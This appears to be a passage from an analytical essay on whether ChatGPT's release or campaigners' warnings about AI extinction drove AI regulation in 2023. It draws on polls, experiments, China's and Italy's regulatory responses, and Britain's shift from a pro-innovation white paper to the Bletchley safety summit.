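Internet searches show the same pattern as the news counts. Searches for AI surged immediately after ChatGPT's release, according to Ryazanov and colleagues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through both letters and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides among people who had confided in chatbots. Google's public figures are relative, so "near zero" can still mean many searches. Even so, people evidently searched far more for the product than for the argument that it might lead to the end of the world.

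### What European institutions wrote about

Officials' own documents are a closer guide to what they were thinking than news coverage, which is only a rough one. Several groups have analysed European documents from before and after the shock.

Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025), in *Post-GPT Policy*, studied how writing about risk changed with ChatGPT and the AI Act. Their collection, described in Aalto University's *Corpora of AI discourse 2020-2024*, contains 432 news articles and 374 policy-related documents from 2021 to 2023. The prominent themes were cybersecurity, the uneven spread of computing resources between regions, education and AI literacy, and the effects of risks that occur at scale. The last could include a catastrophe, but it could equally mean an ordinary error that one popular model repeats to millions of people. A ministry could have had the other three concerns without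 hearing any warnings about extinction.

Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the underlying stories in the European Parliament's documents barely changed from 2020 to 2024. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, a German internet research institute unconnected to the Center for AI Safety, describes Parliament as believing throughout that politics could govern AI and that Europe needed coordinated rules. ChatGPT had little effect on these beliefs.

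Parliament added duties for foundation models in June 2023, but its reasons for regulating AI stayed much the same. This fits the window view better than the view that either the shock of ChatGPT or the warnings transformed how legislators saw AI. Part of the stability may come from the method, though, because an analysis that looks for heroes, beneficiaries and faith in regulation can find the same story in two texts that regulate quite different things.

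*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) compares EU policies from before and after the AI Act, rather than before and after ChatGPT. The emphasis on risk and data protection stayed steady, while attention to AI's environmental impact and the future of work declined. The earlier documents set out ethical ambitions, and the later ones dealt with enforcement, documentation and risk assessment. Most legislation changes in a similar way once people have to comply with it, so the decline is poor evidence that either ChatGPT or the warnings shaped policy.

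### Polls before, between and after

The ideal poll would have asked similar samples the same question in the autumn of 2022, in early March 2023 and again that summer. Pew's surveys of American adults come fairly close. The share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37 per cent in November 2021, 38 per cent in December 2022 and 52 per cent in August 2023.

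The middle survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when many Americans had yet to hear of it, so it indicates little more than that the release did not immediately alarm the public. The 14-point rise came in a period that included ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users, the release of GPT-4 and both letters. A survey in the second week of March, before GPT-4 and the letters, would have helped more than later surveys to separate their effects from those of ChatGPT's growth.

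Later polls give some indication of where worry comes from. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* describes an international survey in which 43 per cent of respondents had personally experienced or witnessed many of the harms in question. People with that experience would not need campaigners to make them uneasy. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found more concern than excitement across 25 countries in 2025, but by then no respondent could be assumed to be unfamiliar with either the technology or the warnings.

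People can worry about a problem without ranking it high among those a government should solve, a ranking political scientists call salience. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit organisation that wants to make AI risk a public priority, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Its report, *On the Razor's Edge* (Trippenbach et al., 2025), presented the results as proof of a public "ready to mobilize". But Trippenbach and colleagues, several of whom work for the foundation or its partners, acknowledge that AI itself ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

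People did worry about how AI might affect things they already cared about. In the same surveys, 60 per cent were concerned about human relationships and 57 per cent about jobs. Only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

AI may have moved up the list since then. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy security. The two surveys used different questions and covered different countries, so they don't establish a trend.

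If AI ranked low with voters in 2025, after more than two years of intense coverage, voters are unlikely to have been demanding action in the spring of 2023. This weakens the version of the capability view in which the public tried the chatbot, became alarmed and pushed politicians to act, but not the version in which ministers and officials tried it themselves. Research on agenda-setting, which Bruinsma and colleagues review, gives some reason to expect heavy coverage to make voters treat an issue as important. Swedish voters did respond this way on other subjects, but the effect seems to have been slow with AI.

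### Whether extinction warnings crowded out present harms

The argument over whether talk of extinction was a distraction began before the letters. Six days after the piece about Russian roulette, *Göteborgs-Posten* published another, whose headline translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, who co-wrote it, later helped write the Swedish study, for which a colleague classified her article to avoid a conflict of interest.

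By the summer the complaint had become common. The editors of *Nature* called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive" in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and argues against. In *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued for attention to the harm AI was already doing, and complained that too much of the research behind AI policy came from companies or company-funded academics. The critics' underlying thought is that attention is limited, so time spent on extinction leaves less for bias, surveillance or lost jobs.

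Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

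Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The extinction headlines modestly raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In every group of the third experiment, people still considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

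The results on distraction were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered the rated seriousness of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, as the critics would have predicted, but that result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. The third and largest experiment found no clear effect in either direction. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems fair.

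*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a response to the experiments, goes further and advises readers to assume by default that one worry about AI does not displace another. It also notes that Hoes announced the paper on the experiments by contrasting present threats with "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had was probably against the people her finding helped. The stronger claim, that the worries reinforce each other, rests on the first experiment, and the third supported it only weakly.

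But most critics were concerned about newspaper space and legislators' time, where one subject can displace another, rather than the beliefs of individual readers. There is little sign of such displacement in newspapers. Total coverage grew so fast that almost every AI topic gained space. Articles on artificial general intelligence kept the same small share, and much of the new alarm was about fraud. Swedish opinion writers likewise gave most of the extra space to short-term risks.

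It is harder to judge whether catastrophe displaced other topics from legislators' time, because summit sessions and hours of debate on a bill are limited. The best European candidate for displacement is the decline in attention to work and the environment after the AI Act, but compliance rather than catastrophe took their place.

### Which warnings people find persuasive

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues studied 1,063 Americans to learn whether messages make people act, which is a different question from whether messages alarm them. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant saw four messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times.

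Jobs came first, children second, and existential risk last. According to the abstract, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the fuller results it came last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers suggest it ranked low because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

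The method forces a ranking, so one theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. A message about extinction could persuade people and still lose every comparison with one about their children. Three messages per theme is also a small sample of the possible arguments, and one badly received line about AI as a therapist was enough to lower the average for mental health. Finally, participants only chose between sentences on a screen and did not have to sign anything or call a member of Congress.

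With those reservations, the result agrees with the search data and the Seismic surveys. The extinction-risk argument is probably a poor way to start a mass movement. But there was no mass movement in 2023, so this conclusion is less relevant to that year than it first appears.

### From opinion to policy

Headlines that change opinion in an experiment may still have little effect on policy. Hoes and Gilardi showed participants the headlines, but a campaign has to reach its readers. They also measured the response in the same sitting, whereas a law takes months or years to pass. Suppose, with invented figures, that headlines raise concern by 0.25 points among those who read them, that a fifth of adults read them, and that half the effect remains when a minister makes a decision. Average concern in the country would then be 0.025 points higher, which is too little for a minister to notice.

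Even a large change in public concern would affect policy only if people made the issue a priority, politicians noticed, and those politicians expected some reward for responding. Companies and rival campaigners would also be pushing the other way. An experiment tests none of this, because it varies only what a few thousand people read and holds the rest of politics constant.

The experiments also came late. By 2024 most participants had probably heard the idea that AI might destroy humanity, so Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of five more headlines, not of the first campaign. The first campaign could have had a much larger effect in April 2023, when the argument was new to most people, or a smaller one if headlines work mainly by reminding people of something they already half believe.

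A weak effect on the public doesn't rule out a strong effect on policy. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions largely decide the outcome. They meant this as a reason to mobilise voters, because they expected American elites in 2025 to favour the technology companies. In 2023 the same rule may have helped the campaigners. *Big bang, low bar* notes that before the Bletchley summit, existential risk had already come up in the White House, in Downing Street and in a speech from the President's lectern in the European Parliament. Sunak and the three chief executives he met on 24 May could discuss extinction without most voters being worried about it.

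## Whether either cause produced policy on its own

If a few well-placed people could discuss extinction with a prime minister while most voters weren't worried, they might have managed it without ChatGPT too. A government might also have responded to ChatGPT without hearing from them. Two cases provide a rough test of these possibilities. China in 2023 experienced the shock of new AI capabilities with little campaigning about catastrophe. Britain from 2014 to 2022 had some of the world's best-known warnings about AI, but nothing like ChatGPT.

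### Mill's method of difference

The philosopher John Stuart Mill described the logic of such comparisons in *A System of Logic* (1843), calling it the method of difference. If two cases share every circumstance except one, and a result occurs in only one of them, the circumstance that differs is the cause or a necessary part of it. Testing two possible causes this way requires four kinds of case, with both causes present, neither present, and each present alone.

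| | Weak catastrophic-risk advocacy | Strong catastrophic-risk advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| No comparable shock | China, 2017–2022: binding rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media | Britain, 2014–2022: reports, an ethics centre, a short passage on long-term risk |
| Capability shock | China and Italy, 2023: rules on chatbots, an order under privacy law | Britain and the United States, 2023: a summit, a testing institute, duties on developers of powerful models |

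Mill himself didn't think the method would work in politics. He argued that to learn whether tariffs make a nation rich, one would need two nations alike in everything except their tariffs, and no such pair exists. The table's six cases are also far too few. If governments differed in only five other yes-or-no respects, such as whether they hold free elections or have a leading AI company at home, those five and the two causes would make 2^7, or 128, possible combinations.

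Comparing a country with itself at an earlier date avoids part of the problem, because its political system stays roughly the same. Its economy, leaders and rivals still change, but comparing China before and after ChatGPT is better than comparing China with Britain.

### China's rules before and after ChatGPT

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank, traced the Chinese rules clause by clause to their origins. Most of the dates in the table come from his work.

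| Rules | Draft | Signed | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | Promote approved content; let users switch recommendations off; no unreasonable price discrimination; fair pay and rest for workers whom algorithms schedule |
| "Deep synthesis" (synthetic media) | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | Label generated content; no fake news; review prompts and outputs; remind users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice |
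| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | In the draft: true and accurate training data and output; no discrimination; respect for intellectual property; "Core Socialist Values" |

All three sets of rules make developers file details of certain algorithms in a public registry and assess their own security.

The first two had domestic causes unrelated to extinction. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) begins with Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose what each reader saw. From 2017 the Communist Party treated such apps as a threat to its control over which stories people read. Face-swapping videos then drew officials' attention to deepfakes. In 2020 a magazine article about apps that set dangerous schedules for food delivery workers caused a public outcry, and within a year regulators had added protections for those workers. Companies also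 shaped the rules. Tencent, one of China's largest technology firms, popularised the term "deep synthesis" because it sounded less ominous than "deepfakes".

Advocacy therefore influenced Chinese AI policy. Journalists and sociologists of labour won concrete protections by documenting a visible harm, without a new chatbot or a warning about the end of humanity.

Chinese officials signed the deep synthesis rules, which were binding and covered text generated by chatbots, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The release's effect on Chinese policy is the difference between those rules and the ones that followed.

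Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, says the spark for the April 2023 draft "clearly derived" from the leap in language models that ChatGPT demonstrated and from the public interest that followed. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, had decided that its new deep synthesis rules weren't good enough. Their labeling requirement made sense for fake videos but did little about chatbots that give false answers, and the rules applied only to services provided over the internet. The draft came out 91 days after those rules took effect and covered nearly the same applications, with more attention to text and training data.

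The regulator also finished quickly. It went from draft to final rules on generative AI in about three months, compared with ten for deep synthesis and four for recommendation algorithms. This was partly because the registry already existed, and officials could add another kind of product to it.

ChatGPT gave Beijing a reason to regulate chatbots, but it also made Beijing want good ones of its own. The draft rules required training data to be true, but developers train language models on text from millions of websites and could not guarantee that all of it was. Chinese companies and academics argued that such demands might crush a young industry, and the final version was, in Sheehan's words, "significantly less restrictive".

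### The argument from China

A reader told Barnett that governments wanted to regulate AI even without fears of extinction, and used China as a test case because such fears had less influence there.

The reader dated the deepfake rules to January 2022, when they were a draft, and the rules on recommendation algorithms to March 2022, when they took effect. The argument still holds with the dates corrected, since officials signed both sets of rules before ChatGPT came out.

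The claim holds up well for regulation in general, but Chinese officials had an unusual motive. Sheehan calls information control the overriding goal of all three measures, and the Chinese Communist Party, which already censored newspapers and social media, was always likely to censor chatbots. Its willingness to regulate is therefore weak evidence of what a government with a free press would have done.

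Another reader objected that Chinese officials had worried about more than censorship, and quoted an October 2023 report on AI safety in China by the consultancy Concordia. According to the report, a 2018 white paper on AI standards called for the regulation and assessment of AI systems that "may constitute threats to humans", and a 2019 white paper warned that algorithms' autonomy could lead to "self-improvement". If Chinese officials had these fears years before ChatGPT, China is a poor example of a country that regulated AI without them.

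The 2019 document is much weaker evidence than the quotation suggests. In CSET's translation, *AI Security Standardization White Paper (2019)*, the passage explains why it is hard to understand how a neural network reaches its decisions. It says the autonomy of "today's weak AI" mainly means self-organisation, and that deep learning algorithms can "learn and evolve" from large amounts of data without a programmer's intervention. This is a description of ordinary machine learning, not a warning about a machine that redesigns itself and escapes control.

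The 2018 paper comes closer, and an advocate of AI safety could have written much of what is excerpted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The excerpts say that an AI system, once started, may make decisions with "unforeseen consequences for humanity", and that its design goals should match the interests and morals of most humans. They also say that AI, unlike nuclear technology, can threaten safety without expensive infrastructure. The sentence about threats to humans is more ambiguous, because it could also describe a self-driving car.

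CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018) devotes about three of its more than fifty pages to safety, ethics and privacy. Its preface is mostly about industrial competition, and urges China to "seize the commanding heights" of standards before other countries do. CESI is a think tank under the industry ministry, while China's binding rules came from the Cyberspace Administration, whose main job is controlling online content.

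Chinese bodies continued to write about control in non-binding documents. In September 2021, an expert committee connected to the science ministry published ethical norms under which humans should keep control over AI. The binding rules on recommendation algorithms that officials signed three months later banned price discrimination and required providers to "actively transmit positive energy", but did not mention humans losing control. The objection therefore shows that the idea had reached Chinese officials, but not that it had influenced their rules.

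Some of these ideas had come from Western advocates. The 2019 white paper ranked the Asilomar AI principles, from a January 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, among the most influential work on AI ethics. Another Chinese think tank's paper on AI security, which appears in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), mentioned Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk as examples of people concerned about AI. Advocacy within China was weak before ChatGPT, but the ideas of campaigners abroad still reached the country.

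### How the warnings grew in China

China's advocacy soon grew stronger. According to the summary of Concordia's findings in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a few leading experts had voiced fears about advanced AI as early as 2016. GPT-3's release in 2020 led more academics to discuss the subject, but neither of the country's two main AI conferences held a session on it. In 2023 it became a common topic of debate, and several Chinese experts signed the pause letter and the extinction statement. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia also said, in an interview for Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China*, that discussion took off after ChatGPT's launch.

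The shock thus made warnings more prominent in Beijing as well as in London, but the rules of 2023 did not reflect them. Concordia found that Chinese officials could use powerful tools, such as the registry and the security reviews, to address the dangers of the most advanced models, but had not done so. Chinese laboratories that published safety tests of their models had mostly checked for false or toxic content.

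Catastrophic risks appeared in official documents a little later. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) reports that a 2024 standard on generative AI told companies to be careful with models that might have the "ability to deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". The standard was more exact about speech, requiring companies to suspend anyone who typed three illegal or "unhealthy" inputs in a row, or five in a day.

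In February 2025 China launched an association that describes itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) took this as a sign that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. That September the country's most influential AI standards body published a new, fuller framework on AI risks, according to a second Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis. But a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

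This sequence gives the advocacy view some support. China had known about ChatGPT since late 2022, but its standards addressed deception and self-replication only after Chinese experts had begun to discuss such dangers widely. By 2024, however, models were also more capable, and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration. Foreign governments' interest in catastrophic risk might have influenced Chinese officials more than their own experts did.

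### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's case is simpler because it required no new rule. The country's data protection authority acted against OpenAI four months after ChatGPT's release, under European privacy law that had applied since 2018. OpenAI restored the service at the end of April 2023 after expanding its privacy notices, giving users a way to object to the use of their data, and adding an age check.

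These changes show fairly well what the shock could achieve through an existing regulator. A company explained itself to its users and tried to keep children out. Neither step slowed the development of more powerful models or required anyone to test them for dangerous abilities, and a privacy authority had no mandate to ask for either.

Italy counts here as a case of weak advocacy because the authority's stated grounds did not draw on the pause letter, even though the letter had made the news a day earlier.

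Italy's action covered only one company, and a regulator can issue an order without a parliamentary majority, a budget or a finished bill. The case is therefore evidence that the shock could set off enforcement, but much weaker evidence that it could produce legislation.

### Warnings without a comparable shock

Britain is the natural place to look for the effect of warnings alone. In 2014 Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a detailed account of how a machine smarter than people might escape their control. The same year, the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, was in London.

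In January 2015 Hawking, Musk and more than 150 others signed an open letter that the Future of Life Institute had drafted. The four-paragraph letter came with a twelve-page list of research priorities, including how to control very intelligent systems. Bart Selman, a computer scientist who signed it, said it should inform policymakers and the public without alarming them. Max Tegmark had circulated it partly to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and researchers who thought the press was exaggerating the danger.

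The 2015 letter asked scientists for research, so the lack of a law afterwards doesn't mean it failed on its own terms. It isn't directly comparable to the pause letter, which made a demand on governments.

British politicians had nevertheless heard the argument, and they mostly set it aside. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) tells this history; it comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that studies risks from advanced systems. In 2016 a House of Commons committee worried about bias and recommended further study before regulation. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee wrote that it had discussed superintelligent machines, but believed the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". It proposed a voluntary code under which companies would tell people when AI was making significant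 decisions about them.

Boris Johnson raised the possibility of an AI catastrophe as prime minister in 2019, four years before Sunak discussed it with company heads. In a line of a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, he asked whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". Ritchie and colleagues write that the speech did not immediately lead to any policy.

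The National AI Strategy of 2021 dealt mainly with growth, bias, transparency and jobs. A section near the end promised only to study potentially catastrophic risks, and this is probably the clearest trace of the warnings in British policy before ChatGPT. Ten months later, in July 2022, ministers published a plan that asked regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks associated with AI", which would have ruled out work on extinction.

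The Lords committee had also suggested holding a global summit in London by the end of 2019, on the ethical use of AI. Britain held a global summit four years late, on the dangers of the most capable models. Supporters of the window view can cite this as a proposal that had to wait for the right conditions. But even if the Lords' proposal influenced the later summit, it doesn't explain why the subject changed from ethics to the dangers of these models.

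Eight years of warnings had thus produced little policy that noticeably affected companies. The campaigners' allies could fairly answer that the campaigning in those years was preparation, and that the researchers who briefed ministers in 2023 had learned the subject when hardly anyone was listening. The comparison shows that the warnings weren't enough at the time, but it can't rule out that they became useful later.

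### AlphaGo and the race to invest

AI had caused one other public sensation in the decade before ChatGPT. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at Go, a board game that many people had expected computers to take years longer to master.

The strongest policy response came from China. Ritchie and colleagues report that AlphaGo's victory helped drive Chinese investment in advanced AI and gave impetus to the country's plan to lead the world in the field by 2030. The government published the plan in July 2017, sixteen months after the match. It dealt mainly with developing AI but included a timetable for regulation, which Chinese officials later followed in part.

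The British government's 2017 industrial strategy made AI one of its main themes and promised to lead the world in the technology's "safe and ethical use". Ministers set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 but created no new duties for developers.

AlphaGo did much more to spur investment than to prompt safety rules, and one reason may be that people only watched it. It had no customers, stored no conversations and could not do students' homework, so privacy authorities and education ministries had no reason to act. A finance ministry could still conclude that a rival was ahead. ChatGPT raised the same worry about rivals, and it also had millions of users for governments to protect.

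The excitement also faded. According to CSET's translation of the 2019 white paper, Chinese investment in AI was 55.8 per cent lower in the first quarter of 2019 than a year earlier. The white paper described AI as still between "impractical" and "practical".

AlphaGo also complicates the table. In 2016 Britain had both a moderate shock from a London company's system and some of the world's leading advocates, yet two years later the House of Lords called the risks mundane. At that strength, the two causes together were evidently not enough to produce policy. The shock may need to reach ordinary users, or the warnings may need to come from people building the technology, as they did in May 2023.

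### What the comparison supports

Governments could regulate AI without ChatGPT or warnings of catastrophe, as China's first two sets of rules and the EU's drafts before ChatGPT show. It is therefore wrong to credit either cause with AI regulation as a whole.

The capability shock could produce further rules without much help from warnings of catastrophe. China's 2023 rules and Italy's order dealt with harms that officials could already see in a product, such as false answers, leaked data and content the state disliked, as those who think the shock was enough would predict. Eight years of warnings in Britain had led to no binding rule on advanced AI, which is strong evidence that advocacy was not enough without the shock.

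Measures aimed at catastrophe are harder to explain. In 2023 they appeared in Britain and the United States, which had both the shock and the warnings, but not in the Chinese rules or the Italian order. That fits the view that such measures required both. But the explanation may be simpler, since Britain and the United States were home to the companies with the most advanced models. Most Chinese models lagged well behind, so Chinese officials had less reason in 2023 to test for dangers that only the best models might pose.

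Differences between the political systems directly affect the outcome. China's internet regulator can write a rule, get other ministries to sign it and put it into force within months. Its officials answer to a party that cares above all about stability, and campaigners can't openly organise against its priorities. If the Chinese rules didn't mention extinction, that may be because of who wrote them, and louder advocates might have made no difference.

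The cases also influenced one another, which anthropologists call Galton's problem. Sheehan found that Chinese academics and journalists closely followed foreign debates, including those about New York City's rules on algorithms and a deepfake video by BuzzFeed. They had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act too, but the EU moved too slowly. China's rules also influenced debate in the United States. When Chuck Schumer announced his plans to regulate AI, he called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation", using rules that owed little to fear of extinction as an argument for American legislation. Counting China and the United States as two independent trials would therefore overstate the evidence.

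The shock also varied in size from place to place. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so many people there first encountered it through news reports, domestic imitations or connections that bypassed the restrictions. People in Italy could open it in a browser until the country's data protection authority intervened. The warnings varied in strength too, and the cell for strong advocacy without a shock contains only the quieter advocacy of the years before ChatGPT.

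## How Britain changed course between March and June 2023

The effect of the warnings is easier to see by comparing Britain in March 2023 with Britain in June 2023 than by comparing Britain with China, which differs from it in too many other ways. Rishi Sunak was prime minister throughout, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both come out before 29 March, when ministers published a plan to help AI grow with as few new rules as possible. Yet ten weeks later they announced a world summit on AI's most serious dangers.

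### Catastrophic risk in the white paper

The UK government set out its plans in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Existing regulators would apply five principles, such as fairness and transparency, which would have no legal force at first. The government proposed no new regulator and no immediate legislation. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that leaving the EU had freed Britain to become an "AI superpower". The risks she listed there included physical harm and threats to mental health and national security, but not extinction.

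Ministers did raise the subject later in the white paper, in a box on risk assessment. They planned a central team to monitor risks across the economy, including "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", which they classed as improbable but severe. This was a change from July 2022, when they asked regulators not to focus on hypothetical risks. The pause letter can't have caused the change, because press coverage of it began on the day the white paper came out. Officials don't appear to have added the line afterwards, since the correction slip lists changes only to the consultation questions.

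A researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) called the line encouraging and offered to advise ministers on carrying it out. The public documents don't show who proposed the line. It might have come from years of advocacy by Cambridge researchers and others, or from an official who had spent the winter using ChatGPT.

For the time being, ministers decided only to monitor the risks from the most capable models. They wrote that specific regulatory action on foundation models would be "premature", and that giving their developers too much responsibility would hamper innovation. But they suggested that the law might one day require developers to report models above a certain size, measured by the computation used in training. Cambridge researchers had advised the European Commission in 2021 that the same quantity should be recorded. The idea was therefore available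 in Whitehall before either open letter made the news, as the window view would predict.

### From public services to a safety summit

| Date in 2023 | Announcement | Main purpose | Treatment of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March | White paper | Growth and public trust | A risk to monitor |
| 24 April | £100 million for the taskforce | National capability and better public services | Not mentioned |
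| 24 May | Sunak's meeting with three company heads | Guardrails and international cooperation | "Existential threats" discussed |
| 7 June | Summit | Joint action on the most significant risks | Experts' warning cited |
| 18 June | Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce | Safety research before the summit | Not mentioned by name |

The taskforce began as a way to build and buy AI. In April the UK Government said it would spend the £100 million on computing infrastructure and on AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Jordan Pieters posted the news on a forum for effective altruists but did not see it as a victory for his movement. In *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, Pieters (2023) wrote that the main motive appeared to be faster economic growth.

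By 18 June the taskforce's job had changed. The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research a "key focus" for the coming months and gave the taskforce a part in developing international standards. Ministers still promised growth and better public services, but safety now came first. It had also taken on a different meaning since April, shifting from mostly making products reliable enough for businesses to adopt to understanding what the models might do.

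The Guardian's *UK should play leading role on global AI guidelines* (2023), published on 31 May, described Sunak as rapidly shifting his position while experts warned of an existential threat. He had responded to the extinction statement that week by saying he wanted people "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this". A week later, the law scholar Sanchez-Graells wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* (2023) that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" the prime minister into action.

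The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, was responding to the white paper during this period. Its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* listed heightened concern about "societal-scale risks" among the major developments since March.

### What the shock alone predicts for late May

The April announcement is a good guide to how British ministers responded when they were reacting mainly to the technology. ChatGPT had been out for almost five months and GPT-4 for 41 days, and ministers funded national capability and public services. If the technology had remained the main influence, they would probably have done more of the same in late May, perhaps with rules on deepfakes or exam cheating. They might also have called an international meeting on AI and growth.

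No model released between 24 April and 7 June had an impact close to that of ChatGPT or GPT-4. The warnings, however, grew stronger and came from more eminent people. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and the heads of the three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement. British policy turned towards severe risks over the same period. This timing is the best evidence from any single country that the warnings affected policy separately from the technology itself.

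The most serious objection is that the change of course was a delayed reaction to GPT-4. The model came out 15 days before the white paper, too late for officials to rethink a document that several departments had to approve. Ministers and their advisers needed time to try GPT-4, hear from specialists and agree on a response. The summit announcement came 85 days after the release, which is not slow for a government.

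A slow reaction to GPT-4 explains the timing of Britain's announcement well, but its content less well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government reacting slowly to GPT-4 alone had a 50 per cent chance of making a major AI announcement by early June, and that one which had also heard the warnings had a 60 per cent chance. Britain's announcement would then multiply the odds that the warnings mattered by only 1.2. If such an announcement would centre on severe risks 10 per cent of the time without the warnings and 60 per cent of the time with them, the summit's focus on those risks would multiply the odds by a further 6.

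The result depends heavily on the 10 per cent. If the true figure were 40 per cent, the second factor would fall from 6 to 1.5. The figure could be higher than 10 per cent because British officials had already written about existential risk in March, and somebody who had read that passage and then tried GPT-4 might have become alarmed without any campaign. The white paper's one line on artificial general intelligence therefore weakens the case that the spring's warnings changed policy, though earlier warnings may have prompted that line.

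### Two accounts of the 24 May meeting

The decisive step was probably the meeting in Downing Street or something shortly before it. Besides existential threats, the UK Government recorded discussion of disinformation, national security and voluntary measures that the laboratories were considering. In the same account, it defended the white paper as deliberately agile and described Britain as well placed to lead international discussion, but did not mention a summit.

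TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller version, based partly on accounts from two people with knowledge of the meeting. After a polite conversation about AI and the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing the risks of AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war. He then invited them to a summit Britain was planning for November, and persuaded each of them to let the government test new models before release.

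If that account is right in every detail, it is close to conclusive evidence that the warnings influenced Sunak, because it would mean he questioned the heads of the companies about the campaigners' own text. But the Center for AI Safety didn't publish the statement until six days after the meeting. The three men might have signed it before the meeting, and somebody might have shown Sunak a copy. It is also possible that the sources, speaking many months later, mistakenly placed a later conversation on the more memorable day when three famous executives came to Downing Street. The detail is weak evidence until someone produces a dated record.

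The origin of the summit is uncertain too. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the chief executives discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. According to TIME, Sunak invited them to an event already in preparation. Both accounts could be true if officials had a tentative plan and the chief executives encouraged it. But if the plan existed before 24 May, neither the meeting nor the extinction statement can have prompted it, though earlier warnings could have.

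Ritchie and colleagues rely for this episode on a 2024 article by the journalist Vincent Manancourt. They date events carefully and cite many sources, but they were close to the events they describe. Their institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, works on the risks that Britain was starting to take seriously. One of the three, Markus Anderljung, led a 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, which they cite when describing how the term "frontier AI" became common. People in that position know the participants and the documents well, but they might also find it natural to describe British policy as the government gradually catching up with their concerns. To their credit, they spend much of their history on what the government didn't do.

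### The documented links

Several links between the people who gave warnings and the people who made decisions are on the public record. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited the pause letter in a Commons debate on data protection and argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe. Sunak publicly referred to the extinction statement within days of its release, and the UK Government used it in the summit announcement. About three weeks after the Downing Street meeting, Sunak told a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about risks up to "the most extreme" (quoted in TIME). He concluded that leading on AI also meant leading on safety.

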